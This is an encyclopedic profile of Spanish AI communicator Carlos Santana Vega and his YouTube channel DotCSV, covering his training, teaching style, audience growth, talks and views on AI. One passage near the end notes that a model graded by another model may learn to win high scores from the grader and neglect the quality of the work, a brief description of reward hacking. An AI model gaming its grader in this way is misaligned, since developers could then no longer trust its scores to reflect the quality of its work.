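# Carlos Santana Vega and the Spanish AI channel DotCSV

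## Education and the decision to start a channel

Carlos Santana Vega (born 1992 in Gran Canaria, Canary Islands) is a Spanish computer engineer and teacher who explains artificial intelligence (AI) on DotCSV, a Spanish-language YouTube channel he founded in 2017. Ximo Górriz (2026) describes him in *Carlos Santana*, a profile and interview for the news site Castellón Plaza, as a teacher and online content creator who is best known as a *divulgador*, someone who explains science or technology to the general public. Górriz reports that the channel has more than 900,000 followers.

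Institutions that invite him use similar terms. The University of Murcia ranked him among the biggest communicators of AI in Spanish in *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026), its press text on a lecture he gave there in November. DaSCI, a university research institute in Andalusia, introduces him as one of Spain's leading AI communicators on the page for *Episode 51* (2025) of its podcast. Hosts have good reason to praise their guests, so these descriptions are weaker evidence than his number of followers. They do agree with an earlier description in Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers. It interviewed him in May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, and already placed him among the best-known AI communicators on YouTube in Spanish.

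### AI, machine learning and deep learning

Santana told Górriz that artificial intelligence is almost an umbrella term, nearly as old as computing. It covers any ability of a machine to do something that people associate with intelligence. In the 2022 interview he had given solving problems, making decisions and learning from experience as examples. The definition doesn't specify how the machine does these things, so a program that follows entirely hand-written rules can count as AI. Santana made the same point to Jot Down Kids, saying that either someone has programmed the behaviour in advance or the machine has learned it by itself.

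Santana used face recognition to explain to Górriz how machine learning differs from older approaches to AI. In the older approach, a programmer worked out the logic for recognising a face and wrote it into the program. Such rules might begin with two dark patches side by side and a wider one beneath them. The programmer then needs another rule for when someone turns their head, puts on sunglasses or stands with the light behind them. The logic is very hard to write down because people recognise faces without knowing how they do it.

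With machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead. In the most common arrangement, the program receives many pictures, each labeled as containing a face or not. It guesses the label for each picture, measures its error, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to make that error smaller next time. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. The numbers come to encode the patterns that distinguish a face, so nobody has to describe those patterns in words.

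Santana described this by saying that the machine learns from zero, out of the data. That is a fair description of the rules for faces, but people still choose the pictures, usually label them, and write the procedure the program uses to correct itself.

Santana briefly defined deep learning to Górriz as the use of neural networks to do machine learning. A neural network is a model made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of their connections. Specialists usually reserve "deep" for networks with many layers of units, where each layer works on the output of the one before. In a network that recognises faces, the first layers tend to respond to edges and patches of light, later ones to shapes such as an eye or a nostril, and the last ones to whole faces. Santana's definition leaves out the layers, which is a reasonable simplification for newspaper readers, but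 it would also include the small, shallow networks that researchers used decades earlier.

In 2022, Santana told Jot Down Kids that researchers had drawn a good deal of inspiration from biological neurons in designing artificial neural networks, but that this did not mean the two worked in the same way, or even a similar one. He compared this to aeroplanes, whose design owes something to birds although they fly very differently. He also thought the influence now ran in both directions, since biologists had begun to take an interest in artificial networks as a way to study the brain.

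By 2026 he considered some of this vocabulary out of date. Górriz asked why people say "artificial intelligence" when many of them mean machine learning, and Santana replied that "machine learning" now sounded archaic, just as "big data" once sounded futuristic and now sounds like 2016. In his account, deep learning caused the current upheaval, and the public called it the AI revolution, using the name of the whole field for one part of it. The older terms are still useful for following his career, because people in the field used them every day when he trained and started his channel.

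Santana also told Jot Down Kids how deep learning became prominent. At the start of the 2010s, he said, universities and companies had little interest in the work of earlier decades. The researcher Fei-Fei Li and her team had assembled an enormous collection of images, called ImageNet, and organised a competition to classify them. In 2012, the year Santana turned twenty, one team entered a neural network and beat the rest by a wide margin. He credited Li with a decisive part in all that followed, but added that progress in a science never rests on one person. Neither interview records how he first came across machine learning, so it is unclear whether he knew of the result at the time.

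### Two degrees and a trade

Santana took a double degree in computer engineering and business administration at the University of Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, on his home island, and a master's degree in data science at the University of Helsinki. Górriz names both universities. The Jot Down Kids interviewer mentions the same degrees and puts the master's after the double degree. In both cases the journalist supplies the information, but Santana answered the Jot Down Kids question without correcting it, which is some confirmation.

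That question was what a data scientist is and why the job matters. He began by explaining that computers, the internet and mobile phones have made it possible to record and measure almost everything, and that society now produces vast amounts of data every second. He described data as the raw material and data science as the work of extracting the most important information from it. He listed statistics, machine learning and systems engineering among its tools, so a data scientist may solve a given problem without machine learning.

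He gave the example of a football team that has kept records of its players' movements and statistics and of its past matches. A data scientist applies the appropriate methods to these records to find, for instance, the best plays for winning a match.

Santana did not describe the steps, but a small example shows how the job might work. The data scientist first turns the records into a table, with a row for each play and columns for its details: what kind of play it was, how many passes it took, and whether it ended in a shot. If 12 of 40 short corners led to a shot (30 per cent) and 9 of 60 long ones did (15 per cent), the short corner looks better. Statistics then help to judge whether a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, which is a real possibility with so few corners. Machine learning becomes useful when there are too many columns to compare by eye, and when a play works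 only in combination with others or against certain opponents. Even then, the result describes only the matches already in the table, and an opponent who has noticed the short corners may defend them better next time.

Neither Górriz nor Jot Down Kids gives a year for either degree, and a web search found no thesis by Santana from either university that might help date them. The Jot Down Kids interviewer spoke of the master's in the past tense, so Santana had presumably completed it by May 2022.

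The two interviewers also name no employer for Santana, either before he started the channel or alongside it. A notice for a technology event in Tenerife Weekly (2025) calls him a computer engineering graduate and a professor, though "professor" may only mean that he teaches, since the Spanish *profesor* covers teachers at every level.

### From a shelved idea to DotCSV

Santana described how the channel began in an interview with Jot Down Kids about five years later. He had the idea for a YouTube channel on AI some time before he created DotCSV. He wanted to spread the subject in a way that was enjoyable and open to everyone, but at first he could not bring himself to begin, and he dropped the idea. He returned to it in the summer of 2017. AI was booming by then, he said, and more and more people wanted to learn about it, so he started making videos.

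Górriz also gives 2017 as the year of the founding, so the date is reasonably secure. The story around it rests on Santana's word alone. (He revealed later in the same interview that an AI had written one of his answers, but by the number he gave, it was the next answer and not this one.)

In his short account, Santana did not say when he first had the idea for the channel or what held him back. He said he returned to it because the subject was on the rise and people wanted to learn. He named no particular event that changed his mind, and he did not mention a shortage of material in Spanish, though that motive would be easy to assume.

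It is unclear whether Santana had already taken his master's in Helsinki when he started DotCSV. If he had, he began the channel as a trained data scientist; if not, he was explaining the field while still studying it, or before he had begun his specialist training. Spanish students usually start university in the year they turn eighteen, which for Santana was 2010, and a double degree takes about five years, so he would have finished in Las Palmas around 2015. A two-year master's would just fit between then and the summer of 2017, but it would fit equally well afterwards, and he may not have followed the usual timetable.

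The name is much better documented. He told Jot Down Kids that it began as a joke from the world of AI and data analysis. People who work with data often keep it in files whose names end in .csv, short for "comma-separated values". A CSV file stores a table as plain text, with each row on its own line and commas between the columns. In the football table above, a line might read "short corner,3,yes", meaning a short corner with three passes that ended in a shot. Almost any program that handles data can open a CSV file, and beginners in data science encounter the format very early.

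The file ending ".csv" is read aloud as "dot CSV" in English and "punto CSV" in Spanish. CSV is also Carlos Santana Vega's initials, and he said that the opportunity was too good to pass up. Górriz, writing for a general readership, mentions only the initials. Understanding the reference to the file ending takes a little English and some familiarity with data files, so in 2017 it would have been clearest to people who already worked in the field.

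In his description of the channel, Santana does not ask viewers for such knowledge. He offers to explain AI so that they understand how "the next industrial revolution" works. Górriz calls the description a declaration of intent, and it was still on the channel's profile in October 2026.

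## How DotCSV explains AI and how its audience grew

### What the channel publishes

Jot Down Kids described DotCSV in 2022 as a channel where Santana analyses the latest trends in AI simply enough for anyone to follow, and where viewers can even learn to program them. His videos often combine news, explanation and programming lessons. In *Influencers de ciencia en YouTube*, Buitrago and Torres Ortiz (2022) compared DotCSV with five other Spanish science channels. They found that Santana would explain the technology behind an AI program and then add a short tutorial on coding or using it. They considered the tutorials closer to teaching than to science communication, and excluded videos that were mainly tutorials from their sample.

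Their sample includes three DotCSV videos from between December 2020 and May 2021. One, on combining vision with natural language, had 124,100 views. Another, about an AI that makes art from a viewer's text, had 101,700 views and about 1,000 comments, far more comments than either of the others. According to its title, viewers can use the program themselves, which may explain some of the comments. The third, on strange patterns inside a neural network, had 76,200 views.

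Buitrago and Torres Ortiz chose these three videos because they had the highest share of likes among all likes and dislikes in one half-year, at least 99.5 per cent each. They preferred this measure to the number of views, which clickbait and YouTube's recommendations can inflate. The channel's most watched videos may be quite different.

In *El movimiento youtuber en la divulgación científica española*, Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín (2020) surveyed 50 Spanish science channels, picked out five as professional, including DotCSV, and watched about 30 full videos from each. They found that Santana usually faced the camera and introduced his subject within the first half minute. His titles raised questions that he answered during the video, and he acted out some difficult concepts in short comic sketches. At the end, he looked into the camera, asked viewers to subscribe and linked to his page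 on Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators monthly.

His delivery was otherwise rather sober. Of the six creators whom Buitrago and Torres Ortiz studied, only Santana and José Luis Crespo, who runs the physics channel QuantumFracture, made their own animations and built their explanations on them. Unlike Crespo, who sometimes stayed off screen and used cartoon characters, Santana stayed on screen, used no characters, and kept to a formal, schematic style with notable 3D designs. His titles were less restrained, using capitals and emoji like those of the other professional channels.

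In 2020 his videos lasted 7.75 minutes on average, the shortest average of the five professional channels. The three videos from 2020–21 lasted between 14 minutes 40 seconds and 20 minutes 45 seconds. He may have moved to longer videos, or viewers may have given their best ratings to the long ones.

The number of videos is less certain. Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín give ranges that imply between 82 and 100 by mid-2020. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz give a total of 11 for May 2021 but count 13 for that year alone, so the 11 must be a misprint. Thirteen videos by May would be about three a month.

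Santana has also made a series called Data Coffee, which he also releases as audio, but neither study describes it. Universitat Jaume I's *Comunicadores de ciencia en diferentes plataformas* (2024), a list of science communicators and their accounts, lists him with 31,826 followers on the live-streaming site Twitch and 42,781 on Instagram. It lists no second YouTube channel for him.

### The forger and the policeman

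In an interview, Jot Down Kids asked Santana how one programs an AI that learns to paint pictures. He answered by explaining the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks compete. The generator produces images, and the discriminator judges whether an image is real or fake. He compared the generator to a thief forging banknotes and the discriminator to a policeman trying to spot the forgeries. As the policeman improves, the thief has to make better forgeries.

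He prepared the comparison by pointing out that an image is a set of pixels, and that a computer stores each pixel as numbers. A program that learns to produce the right combination of numbers can therefore produce a dog, a house or the Mona Lisa. The training then repeats a short loop, which he described only in outline:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image.
2. The discriminator receives this forgery and a real painting, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real.
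3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that real paintings score higher and forgeries lower.
4. The program then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that its next forgeries score higher.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two networks are adversaries. Suppose the discriminator gives a forgery a score of 0.2. A common measure of the generator's error is minus the natural logarithm of that score, or about 1.61. The discriminator's error on the same forgery is minus the logarithm of 0.8, or about 0.22. If the next forgery scores 0.5, which means the discriminator is only guessing, the generator's error falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's rises to the same value.

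Santana simplified an important step when he said that the generating AI receives a pile of famous paintings to learn from. In the standard design, only the discriminator receives them. The generator gets random numbers and corrections based on the discriminator's scores. The thief in the story therefore never sees a genuine banknote and improves only by getting caught. The corrections are also more helpful than a real policeman's feedback to a forger would be, because the program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score.

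He called GANs one of the most powerful tools ever developed for making artificial images. That was reasonable in May 2022, but it dated quickly. Stable Diffusion, which was released to the public that August, is a diffusion model, a different kind of model from GANs. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and they make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

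### An extra hour of study

The calculation that determines how to improve a generator uses derivatives, and the magazine asked Santana why these are so important. He said that pupils who ask what a derivative is good for are frustrated that nobody has told them why they must learn it when they could be with friends or playing Minecraft. He then offered two uses: the physics of jumps in a game such as Fortnite, and the training of AI.

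He defined a derivative as a mathematical tool for finding out how one quantity will change when we alter the things it depends on. His example was a pupil who studies mathematics for an extra hour each day and wants to know how much the final grade will rise. A derivative could supply that figure, and the pupil could use it to decide whether the hour is worthwhile. (He added that it is.)

The example shows correctly what a derivative is for, but an hour is a large step. A derivative is the rate of change at one point, so it predicts well only for small changes. Suppose a pupil who studies h hours a day gets a grade of 10h/(h + 1) out of ten. At one hour, the grade is 5 and the derivative is 2.5 points per hour. Five more minutes raise the grade by 0.2, almost exactly as the derivative predicts, but a whole extra hour raises it by only 1.7 rather than 2.5.

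In training, the program changes its own internal numbers where the pupil changed the hours, and it measures an error where the pupil had a grade. The simplest possible model (again an invented example, not one of Santana's) has a single internal number w and predicts w·x. Let x be 2 and let the correct answer be 6. The squared error and its derivative are:

E = (w·x − 6)²

dE/dw = 2·(w·x − 6)·x

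If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2. The squared error is 16 and the derivative is 2·(−4)·2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. The program multiplies the derivative by a small step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

w = 1 − 0.1·(−16) = 2.6

The model now predicts 5.2, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92, close to the ideal value of 3, and the error to about 0.03. The step size matters, however. With a step size of 0.3, w would have jumped from 1 to 5.8 and the error would have risen to about 31. A large neural network works on the same principle, with a derivative for each of its millions or billions of internal numbers.

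### The answer an AI wrote

The interviewer asked Santana about a video in which he had said the next great revolution would come in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. Santana gave his reasons, then invited the interviewer to go back to the third question and revealed that an AI had written the answer.

By that count, it is the answer to whether AI already surrounds us. The answer is yes, with voice assistants, translation programs and the recommendations on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube as examples, followed by a list of fields such as medicine and farming. It is accurate but very general and has none of the comparisons Santana uses elsewhere, though this is much easier to notice in hindsight.

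He did not say which language model (a neural network that learns from text and can continue or answer it) he had used, how many attempts it took, or whether he edited the result. The trick shows that a model could already produce one passable paragraph in May 2022, but not how often readers would have been fooled, since he chose the question and nobody counted how many were fooled.

To explain bias, he again gave readers a chance to make the mistake before he described it. He asked them to imagine a story in which someone with twenty years' experience of chest surgery saves a patient after a seven-hour operation. Spanish lets a speaker leave out the subject of a sentence, so the story can be told without giving the surgeon's sex. He said most people would probably have pictured a man. An AI trained on data from the same society can pick up the same habit. His example was Google Translate,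 which until shortly before had always made the doctor male and the nurse female.

### Other Spanish-language videos about AI

Explanations like this seem to be unusual on Spanish-language YouTube. *YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) found 36,662 videos about AI in Spanish published between January 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 514 had the question of what AI is in their titles. Padilla analysed the captions of the 31 that had more than 10,000 views.

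Most of the creators explained AI by comparing it to human intelligence, and described machines as thinking, reasoning and deciding like people. Even channels devoted to AI did this. The one clear exception was a mathematics channel that defined AI as a branch of mathematics. Technical explanations were scarce and shallow. Some creators mentioned neural networks but said only that they imitate the brain. Six of the 31 videos raised the possibility of a machine uprising.

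Padilla does not name the channels, so readers cannot tell whether DotCSV is among them. The study describes the setting Santana works in rather than his channel.

In his 2022 interview, Santana also defined AI in terms of human intelligence and gave two pieces of software the human roles of thief and policeman. But he explained what each network receives and has to produce, and he used his comparison with aeroplanes to warn against equating such networks with the brain. Padilla found no such warning in any of the 31 videos. A magazine interview is only indirect evidence of what Santana says on YouTube, though Buitrago and Torres Ortiz did find that his videos explained the processes behind AI programs.

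Padilla's study relies on captions, which record what a creator says but not what an animation shows. A video that explains a mechanism partly in pictures would therefore look less technical than it is, a problem that would particularly affect a channel like DotCSV. Padilla also concedes that without an agreed definition of AI the study can't establish whether the creators' definitions are accurate, yet elsewhere calls the comparison with humans inaccurate. The finding that few videos explain how AI works is stronger than that judgment because it doesn't depend on any definition.

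### Subscribers

Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín recorded 248,000 subscribers for DotCSV in the first seven months of 2020, and Buitrago and Torres Ortiz recorded 423,000 in May 2021. Tenerife Weekly's *Exciting Lineup at Technological Santa Cruz* (2024) gave the next dated count, more than 750,000 in March 2024. Górriz reported more than 900,000 in October 2026.

Universitat Jaume I lists an audience of 636,000 for DotCSV without giving a date. The count is presumably from between May 2021 and March 2024. In the same list, the university describes the channel's Facebook page as inactive since 2021, which suggests the count is from 2022 or later.

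The dated counts give these rough rates of growth:

| Period | Subscribers gained | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 to the first seven months of 2020 | 248,000 | 7,000 to 9,000 |
| First seven months of 2020 to May 2021 | 175,000 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| May 2021 to March 2024 | about 327,000 | about 10,000 |
| March 2024 to October 2026 | about 150,000 | about 5,000 |

DotCSV built much of its audience before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By May 2021, a year and a half earlier, it already had more than half the subscribers it would have in March 2024. Its average subscriber growth between those two dates was also no higher than in the period before. There may still have been a surge in early 2023, since no dated count from around the release is available and an average over almost three years could easily hide one.

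DotCSV's fastest recorded growth came in 2020–21, when its total views almost doubled, from 8.5 million to 16.1 million. This was a difficult time for many science channels. According to Buitrago and Torres Ortiz, YouTube changed its algorithms in August 2020 in ways that favoured short and controversial videos, and several Spanish-speaking science creators announced that they were leaving.

Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín noted that DotCSV's views far exceeded its subscribers and concluded that Santana had trouble turning viewers into a loyal community. This is weak evidence, because one subscriber can watch many videos. By their own figures, DotCSV had about 34 views per subscriber, while Jaime Altozano's music channel, the largest of the five, had about 78. The lower figure could mean that DotCSV's viewers were quicker to subscribe or that its subscribers watched less.

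The slowdown after March 2024 is fairly certain even though both subscriber counts are rounded. Even if the channel had just under a million subscribers in October 2026, it would have gained only about 8,000 a month since March 2024, compared with roughly 9,000 a month from its founding until then. Santana does not explain the change in any of his interviews cited here. Competition may have contributed, since Padilla found many Spanish-language videos about AI from 2023 and 2024 alone. DotCSV may also have already reached many of the Spanish speakers who wanted a channel of its kind.

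## Teaching, talks and public views on the future of AI

Santana also teaches and gives talks, though less information is available about this work than about DotCSV. In 2022 he told Jot Down Kids that the channel was very demanding, and that he easily spent more hours on it than he should because he set his own limits. This suggests that DotCSV was his main occupation at the time.

### Teaching

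Only Tenerife Weekly mentions a specific teaching post. In March 2024 it called him professor of "Machine Learning & Data Science" at the "School of Industrial Organization". The site appears to have translated the article from the Canarian newspaper Diario de Avisos, so the school is probably the Escuela de Organización Industrial, a public business school in Spain. A search of the school's own pages did not confirm the post. It is unclear when he started there, whether he taught a full course or a few classes, and whether he still does. Górriz described him as a teacher in October 2026 but did not name a school.

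The Tenerife article credits another speaker with national and international awards but mentions none for Santana. DaSCI and Górriz also introduce him without mentioning a prize, company post or sponsor. Hosts like to mention prizes, so he may not have had a major one, but short introductions leave a lot out.

When Jot Down Kids asked Santana which programming language to learn, he replied that learning to program means learning two things. One is how to break a problem into parts and find an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, that solves it. The other is a language for turning that procedure into instructions a machine can follow. He recommended starting with Scratch, in which beginners build programs from coloured blocks, and then moving to Python, which has a friendly syntax and is useful for programming AI.

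In the football example, a pupil who wants to know how often short corners lead to a shot has to count the short corners and the shots that followed them, then divide the shots by the corners. These steps are the same in Scratch and Python. Language models can now write the Python from a plain description, so the programming language is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022. The pupil still has to decide what to count and notice when the answer is wrong.

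### Talks and podcasts

Santana was the first guest on *Cuidado con las macros ocultas* ("Beware of hidden macros"), a podcast by the Castellón technology company Cuatroochenta. Górriz dates his appearance to about five years before October 2026. In an undated launch notice, the company announced a monthly programme about technology for business, starting on 7 September. The first question it listed was where AI could be useful in a business. The notice doesn't name Santana, but his episode was probably about that question and probably came out on 7 September 2021.

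He was next due to speak on 14 March 2024 at Technological Santa Cruz, an event at the Guimerá Theatre in Santa Cruz de Tenerife. The city's Development Society organised it and limited each speaker to 20 minutes. Santana was scheduled between Google Cloud's manager for Spain and Portugal and the co-founder of a virtual-reality studio. Tenerife Weekly calls him an expert in AI and lists the value of AI to business among the event's subjects, but gives no title for his talk. The article appeared four days before the event, so it describes only the organisers' plans.

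In November 2025, DaSCI published a podcast episode it had recorded with Santana at the Third Andalusian Artificial Intelligence Congress. The regional government held the congress in Granada, according to Universidad de Jaén's *El Vicerrector de Estrategia y Universidad Digital participa en el III Congreso* (2025). It is unclear whether he also gave a talk there. DaSCI's summary of the episode lists questions but not his answers, so readers can't safely attribute the opinions in it to him.

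Some of the questions are leading. One is why the European Union's AI Act has become obsolete now that generative AI can produce text, images and other content, but whether the law is obsolete is debatable. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models before it came into force in August 2024. Another question is whether there will be an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse after high expectations, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s.

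The most technical question is how AI can get past "unverifiable" problems, such as software architecture and creative writing. Developers now train many models on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, a model might attempt a programming exercise eight times and pass an automatic test three times. Training then makes answers like those three more likely. No person has to mark the attempts, so developers can repeat this on a very large scale.

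No automatic test can determine whether a novel is good, or whether a large program will still be easy to change in five years. Another model can grade such work faster than people can, but the model in training may then learn to get high scores from the grader instead of writing well.

Cuatroochenta invited Santana back for its fifteenth anniversary. On 16 September 2026 he recorded a new episode with Genís Roca and Cristina Bescós before an audience at Universitat Jaume I in Castellón. Górriz interviewed him on that occasion.

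On 12 November 2026, Santana gave the main lecture at Road to Talent Arena, an event at the University of Murcia. The lecture's title, "El futuro de la IA: más allá del hype" ("The future of AI: beyond the hype"), is very similar to that of the DaSCI episode a year earlier, "AI, Beyond the Hype". More than 300 technology students and professionals attended, according to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*. Mobile World Capital Barcelona organised the event with a government ministry as a preview of a large developers' conference in Barcelona. Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI took part in the opening.

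Santana described how AI had gone from generating images, videos, music and text to being present everywhere. He then discussed how it might advance and what that would mean for society, and he encouraged the audience to separate current promises about AI from its real potential. The university's press text gives no example of a promise he considered empty, so it is hard to tell how sceptical he was in the lecture.

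### Strong AI and consciousness

His views from 2022 are easier to assess because Jot Down Kids printed his answers in full. When the magazine asked him to explain strong AI, he began with what he called weak or narrow AI, which does one task well and nothing else. He said an AI that has learned to sort pictures of dogs and cats will be very good at it but won't be able to sort dragons and dinosaurs.

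A simple classifier has this limit because it has one output for each category in its training. If it was trained only on "dog" and "cat", it has no output for "neither" and must divide its confidence between the two, so it might label a dragon 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent cat.

Santana contrasted this with the human brain, which can learn a language, prepare food and solve the day's Wordle puzzle. Strong AI would have the same versatility. He called it a much-desired goal that people were working on, but gave no date.

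Some systems were already less narrow than his example. In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model that could sort pictures into named categories without extra training for those categories. In May 2022, the month of the interview, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

By late 2026, a single general-purpose language model can tell dragons from dinosaurs, write in dozens of languages, program, and solve hard mathematical problems. Such models are clearly not narrow in Santana's sense. However, he also described a brain that learns its many tasks over a lifetime, whereas a language model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training. The model can use new information during a conversation, but it does not usually retain it afterward unless someone stores the information or trains the model again.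 Whether strong AI has arrived depends partly on how much weight one gives to continuous learning.

The term "strong AI" also has an older meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Santana used it only to mean breadth of ability, for which researchers now more often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). He treated consciousness as a separate question.

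When the magazine asked whether we would ever see a conscious AI, he guessed not and called it quite improbable, though AI had often surprised him. He said AI had made spectacular progress, but its path so far was not leading towards consciousness, which he considered very different from intelligence. He also asked how we could know if someone did create a conscious AI.

If the two are as different as he said, a machine's growing ability is not enough to show that it is becoming conscious, though they may still be related. His final question also makes his forecast harder to support, because without a way to recognise consciousness in a machine, it is difficult to tell whether the field is getting closer to it. Researchers still have no agreed test, so later progress has not shown whether he was right.

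### Bias and ethics

Santana said that translations that make doctors male and nurses female, as Google's did, also help to perpetuate gender bias. He added that Google Translate offered both a masculine and a feminine version of "the doctor" by the time of the interview.

A translation program can worsen a bias in its training texts. Suppose "the doctor" refers to a man in 80 of 100 cases in those texts. A program that always chooses the most likely translation will use the masculine form all 100 times. If people publish those translations and a later program learns from them, its training texts will be more one-sided than the originals.

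To avoid bias, Santana recommended designing algorithms neutrally and objectively, "without any external influence", and testing how they affect people and society. Tests could catch the problem in Google Translate, but neutral design would not have been enough to prevent it, because a program can treat every word the same way and still reproduce a bias in its data. Google's solution was an external influence, since its developers decided that users should see both forms.

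He also considered ethics fundamental to developing AI. He said that algorithms should respect people's rights and dignity, and that everyone should pay attention to a new technology's threats as well as its opportunities. He quoted Spider-Man's line about great power and great responsibility, and called for well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone working in AI, including himself, would agree to join.

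He did not say what should happen to a developer who refused. This is a serious gap, because a company that ignores the rules may gain an advantage over those that follow them. The European AI Act addresses this with fines, and companies that sell AI systems in the European Union can't opt out. But it is a regional law, and the world's leading developers have not yet all agreed to a single framework.

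### Predictions about language

Santana told Jot Down Kids that the ability to master and generate language had amazed him more than anything else in AI, and that he had not expected to see it so soon. He said that from one year to the next, programs that could hardly put five words together coherently gave way to models that wrote paragraph after paragraph in different languages, more eloquently than many people.

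He then predicted that machines would write text indistinguishable from a person's. Attempts to detect such text soon tested this prediction. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. By the company's figures, it correctly flagged 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If a teacher had used it on 100 essays, 20 of them written by an AI, it would have flagged about five of the AI's essays and seven of the pupils'.

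People also have trouble telling programs from humans. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and a program and decide which was the person. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Santana's prediction has therefore come true at least for short conversations, though longer texts give a careful reader more evidence.

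He also expected people to control software by saying what they wanted. For his own video editing, he imagined telling the program to shorten a video by ten seconds or turn up the volume on track three, without touching the mouse. Since 2024 several companies have released AI agents that can operate ordinary programs in this way, often by reading the screen and moving the pointer. In 2026 Santana made a broader prediction, quoted in Górriz's headline, that AI will make technology "much friendlier and more accessible".

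Santana also expected people and machines to form closer emotional relationships before long. When the magazine asked for a plausible film or series about AI, he chose *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, and "Be Right Back", the *Black Mirror* episode in which a woman talks to an imitation of her dead partner. He thought AI had advanced so fast that these stories were becoming realistic. He did not think the writers had rigorously analysed the technology, since voice assistants worked rather badly at the time.

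This was a fairly safe prediction, because some people were already attached to chatbots such as Replika. Such attachment became much more visible in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

Santana was more cautious about quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to perform certain calculations. He said nobody had yet shown that it could deliver its promised exponential speed-up, or knew whether AI algorithms would benefit if it did. The best-known speed-up of this kind is for finding the prime factors of large numbers, which is a very different calculation from training a neural network. The advances in AI since 2022 have been made with conventional chips, so his doubts remain reasonable.

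### The pace of progress

By October 2026 Santana was speaking more generally about the limits of prediction. He told Górriz that people are impressive in many ways but not very good at predicting the future. They are much better at adapting, he said, and quickly make new things part of everyday life. His own surprise at fluent language models is a good example of how hard prediction is.

He nevertheless thought that people were not fully noticing how AI was developing or where it would take them. He said that if the pace of recent years continued over the next few, the world would change enormously.

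The size of the change depends heavily on how one extends that pace. Suppose that last year an AI could complete tasks that take a person half an hour, and this year it can complete tasks that take an hour. Adding half an hour each year gives three and a half hours after five years, while doubling each year gives 32 hours. Both forecasts fit the two observations, so choosing between them would require a longer record.

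A long record doesn't guarantee that the pace will continue. It could slow if funding collapses or if researchers lack good ways to train models on problems whose answers no program can check. DaSCI's hosts had raised both possibilities a year earlier.
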